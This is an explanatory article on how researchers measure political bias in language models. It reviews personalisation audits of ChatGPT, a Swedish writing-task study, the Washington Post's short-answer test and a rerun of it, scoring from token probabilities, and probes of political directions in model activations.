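The raters all judged answers that were not tailored to a particular user. But ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton measured how this affects its political answers.

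The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. Participants reported their politics separately to the researchers, who never shared this information with ChatGPT.

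The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then received the four answers together, in random order and without being told which had used memory. They rated each answer from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

The repeats are there because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers take the average gap between answers with and without memory, and subtract the average gap between answers under the same setting:

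memory effect = (average gap between settings) − (average gap within a setting)

Suppose one user's answers score -2 and -1 with memory, and 0 and 0 without it. The four gaps between the settings are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. The gaps within the settings are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so the memory effect is 1.5 - 0.5 = 1 point.

Across all users it was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. In a separate calculation of direction, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. These analyses are preliminary, and the Algorithms+Elections Project warns that the numbers may change. The result on direction is less secure, because it passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the first result passed a threshold of 0.1%.

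The average shift was small, less than a tenth of a point, but some individual answers moved much further. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, turning memory on changed the answer's rating from 0 to -3, and the answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Such endorsements appeared in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. Memory mostly changed what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial change in tone or in the sources cited.

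The Princeton team summarises the first result as showing that personalised responses "contain more partisan slant". The measure doesn't fully support this, because it gives the size of a gap and not its direction. In the team's example from Ohio, a Republican's answer moved from -1.5 with memory off to 0 with memory on, which brought it closer to the user's party but also made it more balanced. If ChatGPT's default answers lean left, some personalisation for Republicans will look like this, and it is hard to say whether to count it as adding or removing bias.

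Bias in the model judges is less of a concern here than in most studies, because each judge rated all four answers to a question. A judge with a constant lean to the left would shift all four ratings by the same amount, so the differences between them would not change.

Shifts in controlled experiments are much larger. In the study by Törnberg and Schimmel, a single sentence declaring the user a conservative Republican reversed the usual lean. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers who analysed 16 million election answers also found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" swayed models to varying degrees. A real user's history may hold few clues this clear. The Princeton comparison probably also misses part of the effect, because the chatbot can often still see the user's name and approximate location with memory off.

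### Six models and a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on realistic writing tasks in Swedish. The study used 107 policy proposals, 97 from three popular Swedish voting quizzes, which match voters with parties, and 10 that the researchers added. They paired each proposal with 77 writing tasks adapted from real users' requests, such as a press release, a speech or a social media caption. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. The 148,302 attempts produced 146,350 usable texts.

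Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. The team scored these labels from +2 to -2 and averaged them over the neutral prompts. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against:

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

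The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens, sentencing children to prison, and requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents Grok as the only model that stood out significantly. Grok did differ most in which proposals it favoured. Its positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, while the other five had averages between 0.77 and 0.82. But the positions of OpenAI's model, which wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues, were the furthest from the others', by an average of 0.43 points compared with 0.35 for Grok.

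A "pro" score means agreement with the proposal as worded, whether the proposal comes from the left or the right. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the prompt was neutral. On average, the other five models favoured a third legal gender, but they also favoured repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which is a conservative demand. The prompts may partly explain this tendency to agree. The paper's example of a neutral prompt requests an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which sounds like a request to argue one side. However, a tendency to agree with proposals can't explain why Grok differed from the other models, since Grok was further right on both gender proposals.

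Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on the 97 quiz issues. They scored each party's position as -2, -1, +1 or +2 and averaged its distance from the model's position across the issues. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though for Grok they were practically tied with the Moderates, the main party of the right. No difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

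Part of this closeness may be unrelated to policy. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every issue. Its distance would be 1 from a party that always answered "agree" or "disagree", and 2 from a party that always answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree". It would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party believed. The published distances all lie between 1.45 and 1.92, so the team should compare them with this model's distances before drawing strong conclusions from the order of the parties.

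Human coders had not yet finished checking Gemini's labels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models tested. The results still contrast with those of an earlier American study with a similar design, which found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the same sort of text is closer to the political centre in Sweden, where politics is generally further left than in the United States.

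### Thirty words or fewer

In June 2026 The Washington Post published a test of chatbots on contested political questions. The Post recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and gave both sides in the other 57%, as The Decoder reports. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left overall. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

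The Post had told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, with some minor style instructions. Thirty words is enough for one short argument but leaves very little room for the other side.

A critic reran the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions step by step. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
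|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | Similar | 38% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

The word limit accounts for more than half of Claude's fall. For GPT-5.5, removing the limit cut the share by about 18 points, and removing the other instructions cut it by another 28. The critic suspected an instruction not to give "the essay" a title, because the word "essay" may prompt a model to argue for one side, but the experiments were too small to confirm this.

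The last row is more debatable. It keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-wing answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-wing one. This removes questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and rejecting that idea is hardly a sign of left-wing bias. But the critic chose the threshold after the Post published its results, and a different threshold would have given a different figure.

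The answers behind the last row still showed some bias. When model judges rescored them for any preference at all, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's favored the left at least slightly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers mentioned both sides and then slightly favored one. The 30-word test is more like a forced choice, because it shows which argument a model gives when there is room for only one. That is useful to know, and some users do ask for very short answers, but the 80% figure is not the share of ordinary ChatGPT answers that leave out the right's argument.

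### What realism costs

The Post's test was the least realistic of these studies but the easiest to repeat. The critic needed only the questions, the instructions and access to the models to find out how much each restriction affected the results.

Nobody can repeat the Princeton audit exactly. The election is over, ChatGPT's stored memories of the participants have changed, and OpenAI can update ChatGPT at any time. When an answer moved towards a user's party, the researchers also couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to an old argument about taxes, the user's job or something else in the user's chat history. A laboratory test can vary these one at a time, but its invented users may be nothing like real ones. The 160 participants had all agreed to install an extension that read their chats, and they asked the researchers' questions instead of their own.

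The Swedish study is easier to rerun because it used fixed prompts and recorded the model versions and dates. But it did not use accounts, and it weights its 77 tasks equally, regardless of how often Swedes ask for each one. Bruinsma told Chalmers that the team wants to look at conversation history next.

Surveys of raters can in principle be repeated, but Hall considers them too expensive to run regularly at this scale. When results change between surveys, as they did for Grok, the cause could be the new models, the new raters or both. Including some old answers in each new survey would separate the two effects, since any change in those answers' scores must come from the raters.

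A similar step would help researchers study personalisation. Volunteers could donate a copy of what a chatbot has stored about them, and researchers could attach the same unchanged copies to the same questions for each new model. They could delete one detail at a time, such as an employer or a past question about abortion, to see which details change the answer. This method would miss anything else the live product does with a user's data, but other researchers could check the result.

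## Reading the probabilities of words

A model that writes "yes" has also calculated the probability of writing "no". A tester who can read these token probabilities can turn them into a political score, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they compared models with poll respondents. The score can mislead if the model was more likely to write something other than the listed answers.

### Yes, no and everything else

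Suppose a tester asks a chatbot whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15. Before the first word of its reply, the model gives "yes" a score of 2, "no" a score of 1 and "I" a score of 3. Here "I" begins a hedge, such as "I can see both sides", and every other token scores too low to matter. Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, gives these results:

| First token | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
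|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| no | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| I | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |

The likeliest reply is a hedge. Many tests ignore this and compare only the permitted answers:

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

If the tester ran the question many times, about 73% of the replies that began with "yes" or "no" would begin with "yes", but those replies make up only a third of the total. With a real model, a reply that began with "I" could also take a side, as in "I agree" or "I don't think so". If half of the "I" replies hedged and four-fifths of the rest opposed the increase, the model would oppose it in 36% of all replies and support it in 31%. Comparing "yes" with "no" would still give 73% for "yes".

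Calling the 73% a hidden leaning assumes that the model has a preference behind its hedge and that the comparison reveals it. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that this kind of assumption can fail. They gave models a reading question with answers A to D and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the reading question instead. The scoring program still produced a forecast because it used only the probabilities of the five numbers, which for one model typically added up to about 10⁻¹⁵. These forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would answer correctly, but they became somewhat better than chance when the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

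Comparing two very unlikely words can still be informative. In another test, Guo and colleagues had the same models judge whether an answer to a trivia question was true. "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, but comparing their probabilities still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 86% of the time.

Guo and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers and treating a total below 0.5 as a warning. In the minimum-wage example, the total is 0.33. The next step is to check the score against an outside result, which is harder in politics because there is no right answer. A tester could reverse the question and check whether the 73% moves to the opposite answer, or check whether the score predicts which side the model favours when users ask for advice.

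Without such a check, the 73% is best treated as a rough estimate of the model's forced choice. Even that estimate is uncertain, because starting the reply with "My answer is" could change the balance between "yes" and "no". Researchers who report the 73% should also report the underlying 24%, 9% and 67%.

### When the first word and the answer disagree

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that testers began to rank answer options by probability because base models followed instructions poorly, and their written answers were often impossible to interpret. Chatbots write usable answers, but these don't always match the probabilities.

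In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 Pew questions on public issues, each with the answer options in ten different orders. They compared the answer letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. The two differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest.

Many of the mismatches came from refusals, in which a model wrote that it could not share an opinion while its probabilities still favoured one of the letters. But a considerable number did not involve refusals. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatches in five of the six models, though it did not eliminate them.

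Adding a sample question and answer to the prompt, a common remedy, made the problem worse. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", C was the largest Llama 2 model's most probable first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only included an instruction to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

Changing the order of the options also affected first-token answers more than written ones in five of the six models. Part of the difference may come from refusals, since a model that refuses every time counts as perfectly consistent.

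*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, reached a similar conclusion. It had ten open-weight models predict how individual Americans and Germans had answered political surveys, and compared eight ways of extracting an answer, using 32 million simulated responses. First-token probabilities performed poorly on German vote choice, which had nine or ten options, but differed little from the other methods on Pew questions.

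The researchers also reversed the options and switched between full answers and letters. Among the largest models, first-token answers under these variations had a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.27. When the software restricted the model to writing a valid option, kappa was 0.74. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities for simulated surveys. Their models were predicting other people's answers, so the advice may not fully apply to tests of a model's own political lean.

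By contrast, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely matched repeated written answers on multiple-choice items from the World Values Survey, and required much less computation. The results are compatible if some combinations of model and prompt reliably produce an option letter as the first token and others don't. A tester can check this by reading a small sample of full replies before relying on the probabilities.

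### A preference for "yes"

Response bias affects probabilities as well as written answers. *RBCorr* (2026) measures it on a set of questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. An unbiased model should give the two words the same average log-probability across the set, so any difference is the bias, which the method subtracts when scoring later answers. The method also adds together the probabilities of a word with and without a leading space, because the model treats the two versions as separate tokens.

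A tester can again pair every statement with its opposite, even though political questions have no correct answers to balance. Suppose that "yes" scores 0.6 higher than "no" on average across such pairs. The gap in the minimum-wage example was 1. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.4, which lowers the 73% to 60%, so the remaining lean is much weaker than it first appeared.

### Filling in the blank

Some early language models learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used this ability to give such models the Political Compass test. They added the sentence "I ___ with this statement" after each statement, and the model returned its ten most probable words for the gap.

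The researchers added up the probabilities of agreeing words, such as "agree" and "endorse", and of disagreeing words, such as "disagree" and "oppose". The larger total determined the answer. If the totals differed by more than 0.3, they recorded the answer as strong. Totals of 0.55 for agreeing and 0.20 for disagreeing would therefore count as "strongly agree", even if all of the 0.55 came from the word "agree".

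Feng and colleagues tested 14 language models and their variants. BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, and its relatives were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models. The researchers suggest that the older models learned more from books and the newer ones more from the web. But they used a different method for models that generate text, in which a classifier labeled the models' written replies as agreeing or disagreeing. This difference in method could explain some of the contrast.

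Their next experiment avoids that problem by comparing each model with itself. They continued pretraining RoBERTa (a gap-filling model) and GPT-2 on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and Reddit. Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. Most shifts were small, but left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to -3.03. On average, Reddit text moved that score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64.

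This is stronger evidence about what causes a lean than the correlations Ceron and colleagues found between training data and models' stances, because Feng and colleagues changed the data themselves. However, both models date from 2019 and are far smaller than current ones.

### Which sentence is likelier

A tester can also compare the probabilities of two whole sentences, without asking the model a question at all. For a model that predicts the next token, the logarithm of a sentence's probability is a sum:

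log P(sentence) = sum over tokens of log P(token given the tokens before it)

The tester might compare the probabilities the model assigns to "The government should raise the minimum wage" and "The government should freeze the minimum wage". A test contains many such pairs, and its score is the share in which the left-wing sentence is more probable. A score of 50% suggests no preference.

*AmchiBias* (2026) uses this design to study stereotypes about identity groups in Goa, India, with pairs of sentences that differ only in the word naming the group. A model that processes the language poorly will also score near 50%, so the test separately measures whether the model can tell meaningful sentences from nonsensical ones.

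The main weakness of this approach is that a sentence can be probable for reasons unrelated to politics. If people write "raise the minimum wage" far more often than "freeze the minimum wage", a good model should give the first phrase a higher probability. Longer sentences also tend to be less probable because each extra token lowers the total probability, so testers often adjust for length.

A statement's style can also affect its probability. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) introduced 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements that GPT-3.5 generated. It cautions that the two sides might differ systematically in style. In a likelihood test on these pairs, a model's preference for one side's style could look like a political lean.

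One way around this is to keep the sentence fixed and change the prompt. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) measures how probable a gender-neutral pronoun is in sentences such as "Hayden left [pronoun] computer on" when the prompt asks for progressive language, conservative language, or language with some positive quality. If the result for the positive quality is closer to the conservative result than to the progressive one, the model associates good language with sounding conservative. The pronoun's general frequency matters much less because it affects all three results. The test concerns attitudes to language, but a tester could adapt it to terms such as "undocumented" and "illegal" immigrants.

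### Sixty answers from a Swiss politician

Base models are hard to test with direct questions because they often continue the text with something other than "yes" or "no". *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with questionnaire modelling, a method that shows the model a questionnaire that a real person has already filled in.

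The answers came from 192 members of the Swiss parliament who had used Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. Each prompt contained one politician's "yes" or "no" answers to 60 policy questions, including one on a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The model then had to predict that politician's answer to one of seven other statements, such as the claim that everyone benefits from a free market in the long term.

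For each politician, the researchers added up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" and "no" and calculated the share for "yes". The bias score for a statement compares the average prediction with the politicians' real answers:

bias = average predicted share for "yes" − share of politicians who answered "yes"

If the model predicts 60% on average and 50% of the politicians said yes, the bias score is +10 points. The researchers repeated the test with 50 rewordings of each statement, using a tenth of the politicians, to see how much the score varied. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the score across the rewordings.

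| Model | Correct predictions, base → chat | Average size of bias in points, base → chat | Spread for chat version, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% → 64.1% | 12.8 → 28.7 | 23.3 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5% → 83.9% | 9.2 → 9.4 | 25.7 → 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | chat only: 88.8% | chat only: 5.0 | 30.1 → 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 35.1% → 37.1% | 50.8 → 46.0 | 37.4 → 11.7 |

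The examples made every chat model in the table more stable. They also made it possible to test the Llama base models, because without examples "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely tokens. The spread with examples was only 4.6 points for the 8B model and 4.3 for the 70B model.

Much of this stability comes from learning the format. When the researchers replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, the base models were about as stable as before. Real answers helped the larger chat models more. The 405B model's spread was 11.5 points with real answers and 19.9 with random ones.

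Chat training made the Llama models much better at predicting individual politicians' answers, but it sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. About 30% of the politicians agreed that a child does best when one parent stays at home full-time. The 70B base model predicted about 51% agreement on average, 21 points too high, while its chat version predicted about 3%, 26.5 points too low. The base model's predictions were fairly close to even on most statements, so this looks more like a change from near-even to near-certain predictions than a change from one firm view to its opposite.

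It is also hard to tell from the scores whether a model leans left or right. When the researchers labelled each statement as liberal or conservative, only GPT-3.5 erred mostly in one direction, towards liberal answers. OLMo's base version answered "no" every time, which gave it a large bias score that had no political meaning. A model that copied every politician perfectly would score zero, even if it always sided with the left when given no examples.

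Haller and colleagues accept that their low scores for large models don't rule out such a lean. They also found that the last example strongly affected the prediction. Questionnaire modelling is a good way to compare a base model with its chat version on equal terms, but it can't replace asking the chatbot directly.

### How sure a model is

Probabilities also seem to show how strongly a model holds a position. In their parliamentary benchmark, Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues measured a model's certainty by dividing the larger of the probabilities of "for" and "against" by their sum. Ignoring other words mattered little here because the models almost always wrote one of these two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini scored close to 1 on most motions, while Llama 2 7B was often much less certain. Chen and colleagues interpret the GPT models' high certainty as strong and stable ideological commitment.

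That interpretation is doubtful, because chat training can make a model more certain on subjects unrelated to politics. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on maths problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, while the base version spread its probability more widely. Temperature also affects the probabilities. In the minimum-wage example, lowering it to 0.5 would raise the probability of "yes" from 73% to 88%, although the model's scores and the ranking of the answers would stay the same.

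*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that models' probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than people's responses are. A probability of 80% does not mean that the model predicts 80% of people will agree. Comparing one model's certainty across different motions is safer than comparing certainty between models.

### What repeated sampling would miss

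A tester who sees only text could estimate the first-token probabilities by counting answers over enough runs at the same temperature. Reading the probabilities directly helps most when an answer is rare. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used 200 runs for each of its sampled conditions. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has about an 82% chance of never appearing in 200 runs. To find out whether an update raised that probability to 0.5%, a developer would need either thousands of runs or a single reading of the probabilities for each version. Sentence pairs depend on probabilities even more, because a model might never write either sentence unprompted.

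Reading word probabilities doesn't reduce the need to vary the prompt. To measure models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. Reading the probabilities could replace the 30 samples, but the tester would still need all 72 versions.

The advantage shrinks when the answers are longer than one token. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes scoring each complete answer, such as "very important", and making the results add up to 100%. This requires a separate calculation for every option. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) also points out that most commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

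Reading word probabilities helps least with models that reason before answering. Their first token begins the reasoning, so Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after it. By then, the reasoning has often settled the answer. Suppose a model's reasoning favours raising the minimum wage in 73 runs out of 100. After any one run, the probability of "yes" will be close to either 1 or 0, so the tester can't estimate the 73% from a single run. The tester has to generate the reasoning many times and average the probabilities, which takes about as much computation as counting the written answers.

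## Finding political directions in a model's activations

Word probabilities are the last numbers a model computes before it produces each word. With an open-weight model, a tester can examine the activations computed earlier, inside each layer. Several studies have found a direction in these activations that runs from left-wing to right-wing material, most of them using a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

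Kim and colleagues took the names of the 552 people, including the president, who had DW-NOMINATE scores for the US Congress of 2019 to 2021. For each name, they asked a model to generate a statement by that politician and began its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activation of every attention head before the model wrote any of the statement, so any political information in the activations came from the name.

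In Llama-2-7b-chat, each head's activation is a list of 128 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₈x₁₂₈

Here the x's are the activation and the w's are the weights. Kim and colleagues chose the weights by ridge regression, which makes the following total as small as possible:

sum over lawmakers of (DW-NOMINATE score − predicted score)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

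The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit the quirks of particular lawmakers. The value of λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers tried seven values and chose 1. They fitted a separate probe to each of the model's 1,024 heads.

The weights of a probe define a direction. Suppose a head had only two numbers, with weights of 0.6 and −0.8. A socialist senator's name produces the activation (−0.5, 0.5), and a libertarian's name produces (0.7, −0.1). The predicted scores are:

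0.6 × (−0.5) − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.7

0.6 × 0.7 − 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.5

On a graph, each activation is a point, and the weights are an arrow from the origin to (0.6, −0.8). Because the arrow has a length of 1, each of the two results is the distance of a point along the arrow. This distance is the projection of the activation onto the direction. Moving a point at right angles to the arrow doesn't change its projection, so nothing else in the activation affects the probe's result. The calculation works the same way with 128 numbers.

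To test the probes, Kim and colleagues randomly split the lawmakers into two halves. They fitted the probes on one half and predicted the scores of the other, then swapped the halves. They compared the predicted and real scores with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores put the lawmakers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Best head | Best non-linear probe | Best head, shuffled scores | News outlets |
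|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.152 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.140 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.156 | 0.720 |

Many heads in the middle layers reached a correlation of about 0.8. More flexible, non-linear probes did hardly any better, which is the main evidence that the information lies along a straight line. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15. It probably stayed above zero because, among a thousand heads, some will fit random scores by chance.

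Much of the probe's correlation of 0.85 may come from telling the parties apart rather than from placing each lawmaker precisely. Congress was split almost evenly, and a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would reach a correlation of about 0.75. If the best heads did separate the parties perfectly, an overall correlation of 0.85 would imply a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. Reporting the correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans would show how well the probes predict differences within each party.

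The last column of the table shows a harder test, in which Kim and colleagues used probes fitted only to lawmakers to rank news outlets. They took the 400 most popular outlets rated by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles for slant. They gave the models the opening "[outlet] reported that" and averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads. The resulting rankings correlated with Ad Fontes's at 0.72 to 0.80. Nourji (2026) has since extended the method to the European Parliament.

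### Party in 190,491 tweets

Lawmakers' names are an unusual input, because users mostly see a model's prose. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fitted probes to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations on 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam used the running list of 4,096 numbers that each layer adds to, rather than single heads. The probes were logistic regressions, which converted a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers into the probability that a tweet's author was a Republican.

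Tam measured success with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing would give 0.5, and 1 means that every Republican tweet scores above every Democratic one. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. At layer 18 it was 0.945, and 0.935 on tweets left out of the fitting.

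Tam also asked the model directly which party each tweet's author belonged to, and it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. This accuracy isn't comparable with the AUC of 0.945, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model's activations contain far more information than its answers do. An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the cutoff between the parties. Suppose a model gives three Democratic tweets a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of being Republican, and three Republican tweets 40%, 45% and 60%. Every Republican tweet scores higher than every Democratic one, so the AUC is 1. With a cutoff of 50%, however, the model classifies only four of the six tweets correctly, an accuracy of 67%.

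Tweets with no political content further widen the gap between accuracy and AUC. Tam's example is Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus". If 30% of tweets had no political content and the rest were easy to classify, the best possible accuracy would be 85%, because half of the guesses on the nonpolitical tweets would be wrong. The AUC could still be 0.955, because ranking a pair of tweets is a guess only when both are nonpolitical.

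The probe's scores can be converted into a rough accuracy and compared with the accuracy of the model's answers. If the scores follow bell curves, the probe would classify about 84% of tweets correctly, based on the averages and spreads that Tam reports. That is well above the 64.4% for the model's answers, but the probe had learned from many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model had to answer a single question about each one. A fairer test would rank the tweets by the probability the model gives to "Republican" rather than "Democrat" and calculate the AUC of that ranking.

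The method of finding the direction also mattered. Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a direction with an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the fitted probe is also a single direction and did much better. The difference between averages may do worse because it also includes large variations unrelated to party, such as a tweet's length, which a fitted probe learns to down-weight.

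### Breaking the direction into features

A probe reduces an activation to one number and doesn't show what the direction consists of. Reading the 4,096 numbers one by one doesn't help much, because a model usually spreads each concept over many of them and reuses the same numbers for many concepts.

Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), it has a single hidden layer, which may be tens of thousands or even millions of units wide. It learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

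activation ≈ constant + sum over active features of (strength × feature's direction)

The limit on active features is meant to make each one specific enough for a person to interpret. Tam's first autoencoders penalised activity but set no limit, and more than 27,000 features were active for an average tweet. The final version had 32,768 features and allowed 64 to be active per tweet. At layer 18, a probe using these features had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the original activations, so the features kept most of the partisan information.

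To interpret the features, Tam took the ten that carried the most weight in predicting party and read the thirty tweets that activated each one most strongly. Five of the features had a recognisable political theme. For feature 9036, all thirty tweets were Republican attacks on the administration over subjects such as the tax authority and immigration enforcement. For feature 19268, all thirty were Democratic. Another of the ten responded to angry language from either party, with 16 tweets from one side and 14 from the other.

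These names are imprecise. Tam first describes feature 19268 as concerning voting rights and democracy, but calls it progressive legislative advocacy in *The Neutral Mask* (2026). A third feature, whose top tweets were about abortion and guns, was also active in the base model on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. Attacks on the administration indicate a Republican only while a Democrat is president. The features suggest that the direction reflects talking points from particular years as much as a general left-right scale.

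### Four dimensions instead of one

Any single direction forces economics, foreign policy and culture onto the same line. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for four directions instead, following the 8 Values quiz:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
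| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They combined 970 news events with terms for each position, such as "progressive tax" and "flat tax", and had GPT-4o write about 10,000 left-wing and right-wing statements. They then recorded the activations of eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found directions in three ways. The first subtracts the average right-wing activation from the average left-wing one. The second takes the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The third fits a linear probe by logistic regression. The table shows how often each method classified new statements correctly in five of the models, using the best layer for each dimension and averaging over the four dimensions.

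| Model | Difference of averages | Principal component | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | 87% | 66% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 54% | 95% |
| Llama3-1B | 75% | 53% | 93% |
| Gemma-1B | 64% | 50% | 92% |

The principal component often did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, because it is computed without the labels and the largest variation between statements may not be political. A poor result from one method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. In Gemma-1B, for example, one method gave 50% and another gave 92% on the same activations.

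Hu and colleagues also found that left-wing and right-wing concepts could overlap. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. They conclude that the model confuses the two concepts in its early layers and separates them in later ones. But both directions came from the principal-component method, so at layer 8 they may have captured the same non-political variation, such as the length of the statements.

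Some overlap between left-wing and right-wing statements is also to be expected. At layer 20, statements in favour of markets, which this scheme labels right-wing, lay close to statements in favour of civil liberty, which it labels left-wing. Libertarians hold both views, so placing them together isn't necessarily a mistake.

Using four dimensions is more practical because their probes carried over better to new material. When Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on statements from two political quizzes, a probe fitted to a single left-right axis became less accurate, while the four separate probes stayed accurate. To measure a model's economic views, a tester should therefore fit the probe to economic statements.

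### Representing politics and taking a side

All of these results show that models can distinguish left from right, as any model that can write speeches for both sides must. Even a probe that separates Democrats from Republicans perfectly doesn't show which party the model favours, just as one that separates French from English doesn't show that the model prefers French.

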